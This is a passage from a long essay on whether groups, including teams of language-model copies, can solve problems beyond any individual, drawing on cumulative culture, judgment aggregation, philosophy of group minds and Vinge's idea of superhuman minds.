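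They also trained small models on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, using dialogues for some models and monologues about the same problems for others. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, one model reached 38% accuracy with dialogues and 28% with monologues. A different model reached 40% and 18% after 150 steps. This is better evidence that the format matters, but the dialogues probably contained more doubts and corrections than the monologues, and a fairer comparison would have included equal numbers in both. A version of the first model trained on neither format eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so dialogues helped that model learn faster but didn't raise its final accuracy.

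### One solver or many

If one model can contain a society, it is not obvious what counts as an individual. Meyerson and colleagues count each request to a model as a separate agent, while Kim, Lai and colleagues find several voices in the answer to a single request. Kim, Gu and colleagues define a single agent as one process with one continuous memory, so a model that criticises its own work still counts as an individual.

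This definition helps explain how groups succeed and fail. Agents with separate memories have to condense what they know into messages, which loses some of it, but they can make different mistakes because they haven't all read the same faulty reasoning. The voices in a single chain of thought lose no information this way, but a mistake by one can mislead all the others.

However, separate memories aren't enough to make mistakes independent. Copies of a model tend to fail on the same questions. In tests by Fortuna and Bertalanič, thirty copies had an effective group size of only 1.1 to 1.5, meaning that the team's accuracy was closer to that of one solver than to that of thirty independent ones.

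If one model can produce both sides of an argument, a team of its copies shouldn't differ from it in kind, because the model could produce each member's contributions in turn. The case is like that of the aircraft designer with her thousand notebooks, except that the team's members really are identical. A team of different models could still have an advantage, because one model can't supply a fact that only another has learned, however many parts it plays.

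Fortuna and Bertalanič's results on back-of-the-envelope numerical estimates can be used to test whether many copies of one model can replace a team of different models. They averaged the answers of five models from different developers. The team was typically off by a factor of 28, and its best member by a factor of 63. Of the teams made up of thirty copies of a single member, the most accurate was off by a factor of 48. More copies therefore couldn't replace different models, though some of the test's reference answers are implausible, and nobody checked whether one model could have caught up by looking things up or thinking for longer.

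## Solutions that rest on knowledge no single person holds

In most experiments on groups, any member could have learned in an afternoon what the others knew. Outside the laboratory, people often solve problems with knowledge that would take one person several lifetimes to acquire. AI Impacts gives the example of making a pencil, which takes so many different skills that nobody could quickly learn them all.

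### Prices

An economy also depends on facts scattered among many people. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives examples such as a shipper who knows which steamer has room for more cargo, or someone who knows of an idle machine. These facts are local and soon out of date. Statistics leave them out, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality.

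Hayek argues that prices let people act on such facts without collecting them. Suppose a toymaker would pay up to $12 for a kilogram of tin, a canner up to $20 and a solder maker up to $40. At a price of $10, all three buy some. A mine then closes and the price rises to $15, so the toymaker switches to another material. Of the three, he loses the least in money by doing without tin, but nobody had to compare the three figures. He doesn't need to know whether the price rose because a mine closed or because someone found a new use for tin.

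Hayek accepts that a single mind with all this information could conceivably have reached the same solution, but he argues that no mind ever has it. More time to think wouldn't help a planner who lacks the facts, though more inspectors and faster reports might. Today's planners can collect far more data than those of 1945, so this part of the argument has probably weakened. But some of the facts may not exist until prices change, since the toymaker may not find out how well he can manage without tin until he has to try.

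### A ship's navigation team

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how teams on US Navy ships keep track of their position. Near land, some members take the bearings of landmarks while others record them and draw them as lines on a chart. The lines cross at the ship's position. The work can come too fast for one person to do alone.

Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats the team as a single computing system. He argues that a group's abilities depend on how its members organise their work, so knowing the members isn't enough to predict them. Poor organisation can also make a group worse. He found that a group doesn't always do better than one person, and that more communication didn't always help in his computer simulations. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of his earlier work, adds that the members' knowledge overlaps, so the team can keep going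 when one part fails.

Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes a ship that lost important navigational equipment while entering a harbour. After a chaotic search, the team settled on a new way of dividing the work that looked like something a good designer would have produced. Members had planned some of it, but much of the division of mental work came about as each person adapted to whatever seemed to need doing at the time. For example, someone tired of waiting for a total might start adding up part of it himself, which frees his neighbour to do something else. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

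This is a good example of a group finding a solution that none of its members had thought of. With enough time, one member might have designed the same arrangement alone, but a crew bringing a ship into harbour doesn't have that time. The difference between the group and the individual may therefore be one of kind under that deadline.

### Ninety-nine authors

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors about short-lived "charmed" particles. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists then split into five groups and went through more than two million pictures to find 47 particle events. One group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. If the others worked at the same rate, the experiment took about 280 person-years, or seven 40-year careers.

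Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

Suppose one physicist knows how many events the detector recorded, another knows what share it misses, and a third combines the two figures to estimate the true number. The third has good reason to trust the result but hasn't seen the evidence for either figure. Hardwig says we must either accept that people can know something without having the evidence for it, or say that only the community knows it. He suspects many philosophers would find the second option easier to accept.

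Hardwig also considers someone who lives long enough to do the whole experiment alone. He thinks there would be no point, because her results would be obsolete long before she finished. One of the 99 authors expected another team to have a considerably better technique within three years. But this only shows that she would finish too late, not that she couldn't do the work. Hardwig's experience with mathematics is a better reason to doubt that more time is enough. He struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that he could never follow the evidence for relativity, however long he tried.

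### The enormous theorem

Mathematicians have produced a proof that perhaps nobody has read in full, even though they need little equipment and their results don't go out of date.

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 24 rotations that leave a plain cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The classification theorem places each one in one of three families or among 26 exceptions. The largest exception, called the Monster, has more than 10<sup>53</sup> elements.

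According to Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics*, the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages in about 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians, nearly all written between 1950 and the early 1980s. The University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* gives the length as around 20,000 pages.

Daniel Gorenstein proposed the first overall plan in 1972. His plan was to assume that the list of simple groups was incomplete and study the smallest group missing from it. Every smaller simple group would then be on the list, which restricts what the missing group could be built from. Mathematicians had to show, case by case, that the missing group must be one of the known groups, which is a contradiction. Gorenstein explained which cases existing papers covered and where he expected difficulties. A newcomer could then work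 on one case without mastering the others.

However, the proof fails if any case is missing. If each of 500 articles has a 99.9% chance of being free of serious errors, there is only a 61% chance that all of them are. Gorenstein announced that the proof was finished in 1981, but one difficult case had been only partly worked out and never published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not complete it until 2004. Elwes (2006), in *An enormous theorem*, says that many people in the field were sceptical of the proof.

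Ronald Solomon, who spent his career on the proof, told Scientific American in 2015 that he didn't know whether anyone had read all of it. The magazine wrote that he and three colleagues, then aged 66 to 71, might be the only living people who understood it. In 2005, the mathematician Brian Davies had said that no one person would be able to understand the proof as it was then planned. But Remmert and Waldecker believe such a project needs at least one person with the whole picture in mind, and that Gorenstein was that person until he died in 1992. These claims are compatible if someone can have the whole picture by knowing how the cases fit together, without having checked every line.

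One person could probably check every line of the 15,000-page proof. At five pages a day for 250 days a year, this would take 12 years, or a quarter of a career. For checking the proof, then, the difference between one able mathematician and the hundred authors is one of degree. Finding the proof would have taken her much longer, and she would also have needed all of their ideas.

A group can also make its knowledge easier for one person to hold. Gorenstein, Solomon and Richard Lyons began rewriting the proof in the 1980s. Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, reports that they expected the new version to fill about ten volumes and 6,000 to 7,000 pages, which would take five or six years to check at the same rate. (Some of the saving is less impressive than it sounds. Solomon joked that one of their big contributions was a smaller font.)

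### How a population can lose a skill

The proof built on more than a century of earlier work in group theory. Anthropologists call this kind of inheritance cumulative culture. Each generation copies what the last one knew and improves on it, until people can do things nobody could have invented in one lifetime.

But copies are usually worse than the original. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of when improvements make up for these losses. In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The most common result is worse than the original by an amount a. Results vary by an amount that depends on b, so a lucky or inventive learner occasionally does better than the person they copied.

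Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. The best of N results from this distribution is, on average, b(0.577 + ln N) above the most common result, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation copies that best result. Once this process is under way, the population's mean skill therefore changes in each generation by

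−a + b(0.577 + ln N).

Skill stays constant when ln N equals a/b − 0.577. If a is seven times b, this happens with about 616 learners. Each learner then has about one chance in 1,100 of surpassing the person they copied, but there is a 43% chance that at least one of the 616 will. With 100 learners, mean skill falls by 1.8b in each generation, and with 10,000 it rises by 2.8b. The smaller population will keep losing skill over time unless it gains enough learners.

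The model assumes that learners can tell who is best and have access to that person. It also assumes that a and b stay the same as the skill improves, although a better tool may be harder to copy. The threshold rises steeply with the ratio of a to b, from about 11 learners at a ratio of three to about 1,670 at a ratio of eight.

### Tasmania

Henrich applied his model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 people, and their tools were simpler than those on the mainland. Older sites on the island contain bone tools and many fish bones, but the bone tools disappear and the fish bones become rare about 3,500 to 4,000 years ago. Henrich argues that isolation left the Tasmanians with fewer people to learn from, so they kept simple skills and lost difficult ones.

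A population of 4,000 is well above 616, and in the model it could maintain any skill for which a is less than about 8.9 times b. So either the lost skills were harder than that, or only some of the islanders were trying to learn them. Both are possible, but without measurements of a and b for making bone tools, it is too easy to choose values that fit.

The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they lived. He thought differences in hunter-gatherers' tools depended more on their environment than on population size. If fishing was no longer worth the effort, for example, people may have chosen to stop, and the skill would have disappeared because nobody needed it.

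In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticised the whole approach, arguing that evidence from archaeology and from living societies doesn't support a general link between population size and complex technology. They also objected to the assumption that everyone copies the best person in the population, because hunter-gatherers often learn from their parents. If children learned only from their parents, population size (N) would drop out of the formula.

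But mean skill would then change by −a + 0.577b, so difficult skills would disappear in large populations too. Since they don't, either copying loses less than Henrich assumes or people also learn from others. Henrich and his colleagues take the second view, arguing that children often learn first from their parents and later from more skilled people.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific island societies with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. This supports Henrich, but the study covered only ten societies. Population size probably matters for some skills, but Tasmania is a poor test of this because it is a single case in which several things changed.

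### Passing on skills in the laboratory

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues isolated the effect of group size by having people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could then learn from other members of their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, made improvements more often, and were more likely to keep both skills. But a group of 16 also made many more attempts in total than a pair, and the experiment doesn't show whether a pair given as many attempts would have done as well.

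Too much contact between members can make a group worse at solving problems. In 2016 Derex and Boyd used a game in which people combined ingredients to make a remedy for a virus. The best remedies combined discoveries from different lines of development. When everyone could see everyone else's work, they copied whoever was ahead and soon had little variety left. Groups of the same size whose members were only partly connected explored more lines and found complex remedies that the fully connected groups never found.

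In a 2019 experiment by Derex and others, people made a wheel roll down a track faster without needing to understand why their changes worked. They took turns adjusting weights on its spokes, and each person saw some of the previous person's results. After five people, the wheels were much faster, but the last people understood the physics no better than the first. A wheel with four adjustable weights is simple enough to improve by trial and error, but the same method might not work for a bow or a boat. In 2021, François Osiurak and colleagues reported experiments in which reasoning about how things work mattered.

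In 2022, Bill Thompson and colleagues asked 3,450 people to find efficient ways of sorting items, a purely mental skill. A few people discovered very good methods, but these were hard to pass on. The methods survived better when learners could choose successful people to learn from. This supports Henrich's assumption that people copy the best, at least when they can see one another's scores.

### Small bands and lost explorers

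Bostrom argues that individual brains matter more than the collective. Even isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills far beyond those of any ape, which suggests to him that humans owe much of their success to better brains and not just to belonging to a huge society. He admits in an endnote that this evidence is hard to interpret. A small band has also inherited knowledge from many earlier generations, so it belongs to a much larger group spread over time.

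A fairer test would put people in the same place without the inheritance. Henrich discusses several expeditions that came close to this. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived. The two men survived for a while on nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha ground into flour, but grew weaker even when they had plenty of it, probably because they had left out preparation steps that make it safe. Both died. Their companion John King survived until rescuers arrived because the Yandruwandha had taken him in.

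Burke and Wills had human brains, strong motivation and a few months, but they didn't work out how to prepare the fern. They were already exhausted, and healthy people with several years might have succeeded.

Bostrom is right that numbers alone don't explain human success, since no number of chimpanzees has produced anything like it. But the human brain may be special largely because it can learn from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, and much better on tests of social learning. If this ability is the brain's main advantage, it explains why humans have cumulative culture and apes have very little, and that culture explains most of the difference between a modern engineer and a person who grew up with no one to learn from.

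### One person with unlimited years

Someone who thinks groups differ from individuals only in degree can reply that a person who lived long enough could learn everything the group knows. A woman who never aged or forgot would need to learn each skill only once, so she would avoid the losses in Henrich's model. A larger population helps in that model in large part because it makes up for copying mistakes, and she wouldn't need other people for that purpose.

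One person would have trouble keeping up with new research. Scientists publish roughly three million articles a year. Someone who read one an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 1,500 years to read a single year's articles. They could learn everything only if new research stopped or if other scientists summarised their results very well.

Discovering it all herself would be a stricter test than imitating the people who did. More time makes up for having to run experiments one after another, unless she faces a deadline. It doesn't help with fatal experiments, such as eating a poisonous mushroom, because only other people, such as the rest of a village, can learn from the death.

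Her errors would also be harder to correct. Suppose she eats a harmless root on the day she catches a fever, and decides never to touch it again. In a village, someone else would probably eat the root and be fine. She could retest her beliefs every century, but she would interpret the new results with the same habits of thought. Vul and Pashler's experiment suggests that a person's own second guess, even one made weeks later, helps less than a guess from someone else.

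She would have no rivals either. She is like the most closely connected group possible, since every idea she has is immediately available to all her later thinking. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups missed the best remedies because everyone followed the same promising approach. She could decide to spend fifty years on an approach that looks worse, but unlike a rival who believed in it, she would have to keep working while believing it was probably a waste of time.

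In 2019 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues published a study of what happened to research fields after the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were more likely to be highly cited. Outsiders may have stayed away before because the leading scientist and their allies had influence over the field, which wouldn't be a problem for someone working alone. But a field may also need people who haven't spent decades thinking about it in the same way, and a person working alone wouldn't become one of them by working for more years.

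## Whether the group itself is a thinker

Whether a group can solve a problem that none of its members could solve is a separate question from whether the group has a mind. Two people who can each do only half of a river-crossing puzzle may solve it together, but nobody would say that their cooperation had created a third mind. A group might also have a mind of its own and still be worse at puzzles than every one of its members.

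### When a group is only a sum

People who say that a group is only its members added together rarely say what they mean by adding. The philosopher William Wimsatt makes the idea precise in *Aggregativity* (1997). A property of a whole is a mere sum of its parts if it meets four conditions:

1. It stays the same when parts change places, or when similar parts replace them.
2. It stays the same when someone divides the parts into different groups and puts them back together.
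3. Adding or removing parts changes its amount but not its character.
4. The parts don't help or hinder one another in ways that affect it.

The weight of a pile of bricks meets all four, while a clock's ability to keep time meets none, because it depends on how the gears fit together. Wimsatt calls the second kind of property emergent, but he doesn't think it is mysterious. Someone who knows the gears and their arrangement can completely explain why the clock keeps time.

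The average of a crowd's guesses is very close to a mere sum. If three people guess 80, 120 and 130, the average is 110, no matter who made which guess. Grouping the guesses doesn't change the result either. The first two average 100, and counting that 100 twice when averaging it with the third guess still gives 110. The result of a majority vote, however, can change when the votes are grouped. Suppose nine people vote in three committees of three. If a motion wins by two to one in two committees and loses by three to nothing in the other, it wins in most of the committees with only four of the nine votes.

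Even for an average, the answer depends on the property. If the true value is 100, guesses of 80 and 120 average to exactly the right answer. Replacing the person who guessed 80 with an equally accurate person who guesses 120 puts the average off by 20. So the crowd's accuracy is not a sum of its members' accuracies, even though its estimate is a sum of their guesses. In a later paper, Wimsatt says that calling a property a mere sum often requires many qualifications.

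A discussion group fails more thoroughly. In the four-card puzzle, the group may succeed because one member asks what is on the back of the 7, and a replacement with the same test scores might not have asked. Splitting six people into two groups of three that can't hear each other could also change the result, because only half of them would hear the question. Members also talk in order to affect one another's thinking.

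A ship's navigation team fails differently from a crowd. If the person taking bearings and the person drawing them on the chart swap jobs, the team does worse unless each has learned the other's work. If nobody draws the lines, the team gets no position at all, whereas a crowd with one guess fewer would get only a slightly less accurate estimate.

These conditions make exact the claim that a group's advantage is "only quantitative". It means that the group's ability is a sum of its members' abilities. For example, if twenty people can each pull a rope with a force of 300 newtons, and nobody slackens or gets in the way, together they pull with 6,000 newtons. Twenty copies of any one of them would do equally well, so the group differs from a single person only in degree.

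A group can be more than the sum of its members without being a thinker. The navigation team is more than a sum, but one sailor who had learned every job could do them in turn if there were enough time. Failing Wimsatt's conditions for being a mere sum is also poor evidence of a mind, because nearly everything fails them. He notes that almost all the known properties that meet them are conserved physical quantities, such as mass.

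### A court that contradicts itself

A group that has to answer several connected questions needs its answers to be consistent. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges deciding a breach-of-contract case. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
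|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majorities are not. The defendant goes free if the court votes only on the verdict, but is liable if it votes on the two premises and applies the law to the results. Legal scholars noticed this in the 1980s, and List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

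A group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and they can afford the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so each premise passes by two votes to one. If the group follows the majority on each premise, it will give up the pay rise, although all three workers are against it.

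A different voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it must accept any consistent opinions the members might hold, give every member equal weight and treat every statement the same way.

The court example shows why. Under these conditions, whether the court accepts a statement can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two accept that these are not both true. The court must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it also contradicts itself, because rejecting the third means it must accept that the first two are both true, and therefore accept each of them.

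The same argument works for any larger odd number of judges, because the three statements can always have equal support. With an even number, an equal split on one question is enough. In *Judgment Aggregation*, Mongin (2018) calls this result the first of a long list of impossibility theorems.

A group therefore has to give something up. It can let one member decide, or settle the premises first and ignore the vote on the conclusion. It can leave questions open, for example by accepting only what everyone accepts, though this court would decide nothing that way. Or its members can talk until their opinions line up. If the judges can stand in a row so that, on every question, all those who say yes are at one end, an odd-sized court can follow its majority votes without contradicting itself, because those votes always match the opinions of the judge in the middle, who is consistent.

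The choice also affects how often the group is right, and neither method is better in every case. Suppose each judge independently has a 70% chance of being right about each premise. If the defendant is liable, a court that votes on the premises finds the defendant liable 61% of the time, compared with 49% for a court that votes on the verdict. If there was a contract but the defendant kept to it, the court that votes on the premises clears the defendant 83% of the time, compared with 89% for the court that votes on the verdict.

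Groups face the same problem over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If most members say no, the party may have to overrule them or reverse an earlier vote. A party that wants consistent commitments can't decide each new question just by asking its members what they think.

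In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that well-organised groups are agents, meaning they have beliefs and goals and act on them. According to *Collective Wisdom*, a group qualifies only if it has an organised way of forming joint judgments, such as a voting procedure, so a random crowd of pedestrians is not an agent.

The dilemma shows that a consistent group must sometimes take a position that most of its members reject, but not that the group believes anything. A short computer program could count the votes on the two premises and output that the defendant is liable, and few people would say that the program had an opinion about the case.

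### The case for group minds and the case against

In *Recognizing group cognition*, Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) argue that groups have abilities, such as remembering and solving problems, that depend on how the group is organised and go beyond the sum of what its members can do. They focus on these particular abilities and avoid defining thinking in general.

Couples can share the work of remembering. One partner may track birthdays and the other bills, and each knows what to ask the other. In 1991 Daniel Wegner and colleagues found that couples remembered more than pairs of strangers when they could divide up the material as they liked, but less when the experimenters told each partner what to remember. The couples' advantage apparently came from their own way of dividing the work, not just from having two good memories.

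Theiner and colleagues call this kind of group cognition emergent in Wimsatt's sense. They say anyone who rules it out in advance must explain why thinking should be "stuck" at one level of organisation.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015) that a group can solve a problem without itself being a thinker. When three people carry a piano upstairs, the group carries it, even if none of them could lift it alone. But the group is not a fourth carrier. Similarly, a group can be said to have solved a problem as long as several people contributed to the solution.

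Theiner and colleagues could reply that remembering is different, because we would call the couple's process remembering if it all took place in one head. That is true, but then one person would be doing the remembering, and the question is whether two people who remember together also form a single rememberer. Ludwig's argument doesn't rule this out, but it does show that success at a task, however impressive, is not enough to prove it.

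Another argument for group minds relies on social science. As *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (Rupert, 2019) summarises it, our best theories of how firms behave in markets treat them as having beliefs and desires, and we should provisionally accept that whatever our best theories describe is real.

Rupert replies that a firm's "belief" may be a different kind of thing from a person's, just as "jade" is a name for two different minerals. He suggests testing whether two things are of the same kind by seeing whether scientists can adjust a good model of one to get a good model of the other. For example, the equation for an ideal pendulum, with extra terms for friction and an outside push, describes many other things that swing or vibrate. Rupert doubts that a model of a firm would share more than a few fragments with a model of a human mind, which would include perception, memory, fear and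 dreams.

Goldstone and Theiner (2017), in *The Multiple Interactive Levels of Cognition (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, offer some candidates for shared models. One is lateral inhibition, in which units that favour one option suppress those that favour the others until a single option wins. Networks of neurons work this way, and so do honeybees looking for a new nest, where scouts that favour one site butt scouts dancing for another. The similarity is real and may pass Rupert's test for this one process, but he would say that sharing one process is not enough to make a swarm a mind.

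Rupert's strongest argument is that we don't need group beliefs to explain what groups do. Suppose every judge on an appeal court votes to uphold a conviction, although none of them thinks the accused is guilty. One is following precedent, and another fears a riot. Each judge's reasons and the court's rule for counting votes completely explain the decision, so adding a belief held by the court itself explains nothing more.

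The philosopher Bryce Huebner has argued that this reasoning would also get rid of people's beliefs, because smaller systems inside a person's head explain what that person does. Rupert answers that those systems are not usually thought to have beliefs of the same kind as the person's, so attributing beliefs to the person adds something new to the explanation. By contrast, he says, an explanation of what the court does already includes the judges' beliefs.

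List and Pettit reply that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes in such a complicated way that we often can't deal with the group unless we treat it as an agent. Rupert finds this puzzling, because their own book explains how to build such groups, and anyone who knows the procedure knows whom to lobby. Rupert has a point, but someone negotiating with a large company may know nothing about its procedures and do best by considering what the company wants. People also do well against a chess program by considering what it wants, so this is a reason to talk about groups as agents but only weak evidence that they have minds.

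Rupert also argues that groups are too inflexible to be thinkers. The United States Supreme Court issues decisions and does little else as a court, while each judge can also cook, tell jokes and learn a language. A person, by contrast, is far more flexible than the part of the brain that recognises faces. The argument is convincing for courts and basketball teams but less so for a government, which can run hospitals, forecast the weather and fight a war. But a government usually does these things through separate departments, and Rupert thinks flexibility requires the same parts to work together in many different combinations.

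He allows that some groups might be organised like this, and says that much depends on research nobody has done yet. For now, his explanation of the court's decision seems better than one that adds a group mind, and it is consistent with groups being able to solve problems their members can't.

### The crowd in the stadium

In *The Game*, a story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov (1961), 1,400 young mathematicians solve a problem without any of them knowing what it is. They spend a Sunday morning in a Moscow stadium, where each receives binary numbers from a neighbour, follows a simple rule, such as dropping all but the first four digits, and passes on the result. They find it very dull, and after about three hours a student from Saratov walks out.

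The next day, Professor Zarubin asks the delegates who speaks Portuguese, and nobody does. He then tells them they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian: "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should be "effort", and the mistake shows that somebody broke the rules. The delegates had acted as the switches and memory cells of a computer called Ural, running a translation program that Zarubin had written.

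Zarubin concludes that machines can't think, because the crowd translated the sentence without understanding it. A delegate named Golovin objects that individual neurons don't have thoughts either. Zarubin responds by asking whether the air was then full of "machine superthoughts" that no one in the stadium knew about.

Golovin gave up too soon. Zarubin shows that no delegate understood the sentence, but it doesn't follow that the whole system didn't, any more than a brain must lack understanding because its neurons do. Zarubin also appeals to Turing's remark that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, though Turing was describing an extreme view he didn't share. But each delegate was only one switch in the machine, and could no more tell whether it was thinking than a neuron could tell whether its brain was.

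The story doesn't show that the crowd did understand, either. A program that looks up words and applies grammatical rules can translate a sentence without connecting any of its words to things in the world, whether people or transistors carry it out.

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block removed this complication by imagining a crowd that copies a mind. Each of a billion people in China would get a two-way radio and a few simple instructions, and together they would control an artificial body as a brain does, for perhaps an hour. Block was arguing against functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of its role in causing behaviour and other mental states. If functionalism is right, the population would have a mind for that hour, and could be in pain although nobody in it was. Block thought this very doubtful. Functionalists can answer that it seems absurd only because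 we are used to minds made of brain cells.

Even if the functionalists are right, that is little reason to think that committees have minds. Block stipulates that his population is organised like a brain, and no real committee is. The people in both stories also do only what they are told, like the poodles in Bostrom's dog house, while committee members understand the problem and contribute their own ideas.

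Either crowd can also solve the same problems whether or not it understands anything. The Russian sentence is just as useful if the crowd understood none of it. Dneprov's narrator handles about 75 numbers, so if he was typical, the crowd took about 105,000 steps. One person following Zarubin's instructions at a minute per step could produce the same translation in 1,750 hours, or less than a year of full-time work, so the crowd in the stadium differed from one of its members only in degree.

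Working by hand, the billion people in Block's thought experiment could reproduce a second of brain activity in a little under five hours, while one person would need about 545,000 years.

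## Whether some problems need a better kind of mind

If a billion people together formed an exact copy of one human brain, the group could think only what that brain could think. If a problem needs a thought that no human brain can have, neither more people nor more time will solve it. Vinge gave a well-known argument that there could be minds better than ours, able to have such thoughts.

### A thousand years of dog thought

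Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asks the reader to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would surely find a way out after some years of planning, and five years of the prisoner's time would be less than three minutes for the masters. Vinge calls a fast, human-like mind weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would be "more than cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". He finds it hard to describe one precisely, so he asks whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

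He clearly expects the answer to be no. His argument seems to be this:

1. A dog's mind would not reach human insights, however fast it ran.
2. Some possible mind is as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's.
3. So that mind could have insights that a human mind would not reach, however fast it ran.

The claim about dogs is plausible. In 2011 psychologists reported that a border collie called Chaser had learned the names of 1,022 toys in three years. At that rate, a dog that never forgot anything would know about 340,000 names after a thousand years, but a longer list of names gets it no closer to Euclid's proof that the primes never run out. (Some of our advantage over dogs comes from culture, but no amount of teaching has got a dog or a chimpanzee to prove anything.)

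The argument depends on the claim that some mind is as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, and facts about dogs can't establish that. Each new model of pocket calculator may have functions the last one lacked, but once a model can run any program, later models can only offer more speed, memory and convenience. Deutsch thinks minds are like this and that people have already reached that point.

Evolution gives Vinge some support. Humans were the first species on Earth to develop advanced technology, so we are probably not much cleverer than a species must be to do that. This makes it likely that better minds are possible, but they might be better only in speed, memory and reliability.

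Vinge also thinks that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person". A mind running at a million times human speed would reach that point in about a day. If he is right, extra time stops being useful much sooner than the substitution test assumes. But he gives no evidence, and a mind that could keep notes and take up new subjects might not repeat itself.

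### Four variables at a time

The case for better minds would be stronger if we knew what they would do differently. They might be able to keep more things in mind at once.

In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested how many related variables people can handle. They asked academics and graduate students to interpret bar charts showing how the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake. That relationship has two variables, freshness and flavour. Icing adds a third if the difference between flavours is larger for iced cakes, and richness adds a fourth if icing has more of this effect on rich cakes than on low-fat ones. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five.

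People can get around this limit with pencil and paper. If each of five variables has two values, the chart has 32 bars. You can subtract the bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and so on until one number remains, which measures how strongly all five variables interact. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. Ten variables would take 1,023 subtractions, or about 17 hours at one a minute. A mind that could see the answer at a glance would therefore differ from ours only in degree, at least for this calculation.

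People also get around the limit by combining several variables into one. A driver can think about speed without thinking separately about distance and time. But Halford points out that as long as we treat speed as a single quantity, we can't see how distance and time are related within it.

Notes may help less with noticing a relationship in the first place. Suppose a disease depends on ten out of a hundred measurements, and any nine of the ten reveal nothing. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten measurements from a hundred, and someone who can't consider ten at once may have to test these combinations one by one. A mind with a larger working memory might notice the pattern, but it would face just as many combinations, and nobody has shown that it would know which ones to check. Adding people doesn't obviously help either, because three people may understand twelve variables between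 them without any of them seeing how all twelve fit together.

### Darwin and the pigeons

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". He argued that animals have at least the beginnings of memory, curiosity and reason. In 2008 the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli called this view "Darwin's mistake". In their view, animals can learn a lot about how things look and behave, but only people can reason about relations that don't depend on appearances. For example, we can see that a password is to an account as a key is to a door.

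In one of their examples, pigeons in experiments learn to peck one button when 16 small pictures are all the same and another when they are all different. The birds do much worse with only two or four pictures, so they seem to be responding to the amount of variety rather than understanding sameness. Information theory measures variety as log<sub>2</sub> n bits for n different pictures. Sixteen different pictures have four bits, two have one bit, and identical pictures have none. Two different pictures may therefore look nearly uniform to a pigeon, whereas a person finds two pictures the easiest case.

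In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two crows could match a pair of identical shapes with another identical pair, although nobody had trained them to compare pairs. This is evidence against a sharp break, but it isn't conclusive, because the crows could have been matching pairs by how varied the shapes in each pair were.

Darwin and his critics could both be right by the substitution test. Darwin argued that minds evolved gradually, but a small change can have an effect that no feasible amount of extra time would reproduce. In Henrich's model of culture, for example, slightly less reliable copying can make a population lose skills instead of building them up. The human brain may therefore have evolved in small steps and still differ in kind from a chimpanzee's.

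A break between people and animals would make the claim about dogs more plausible, but it wouldn't show whether there is another break above us. Reasoning about abstract relations might be all a mind needs to explain anything, or it might be just one of many abilities a mind could have.

### Problems and mysteries

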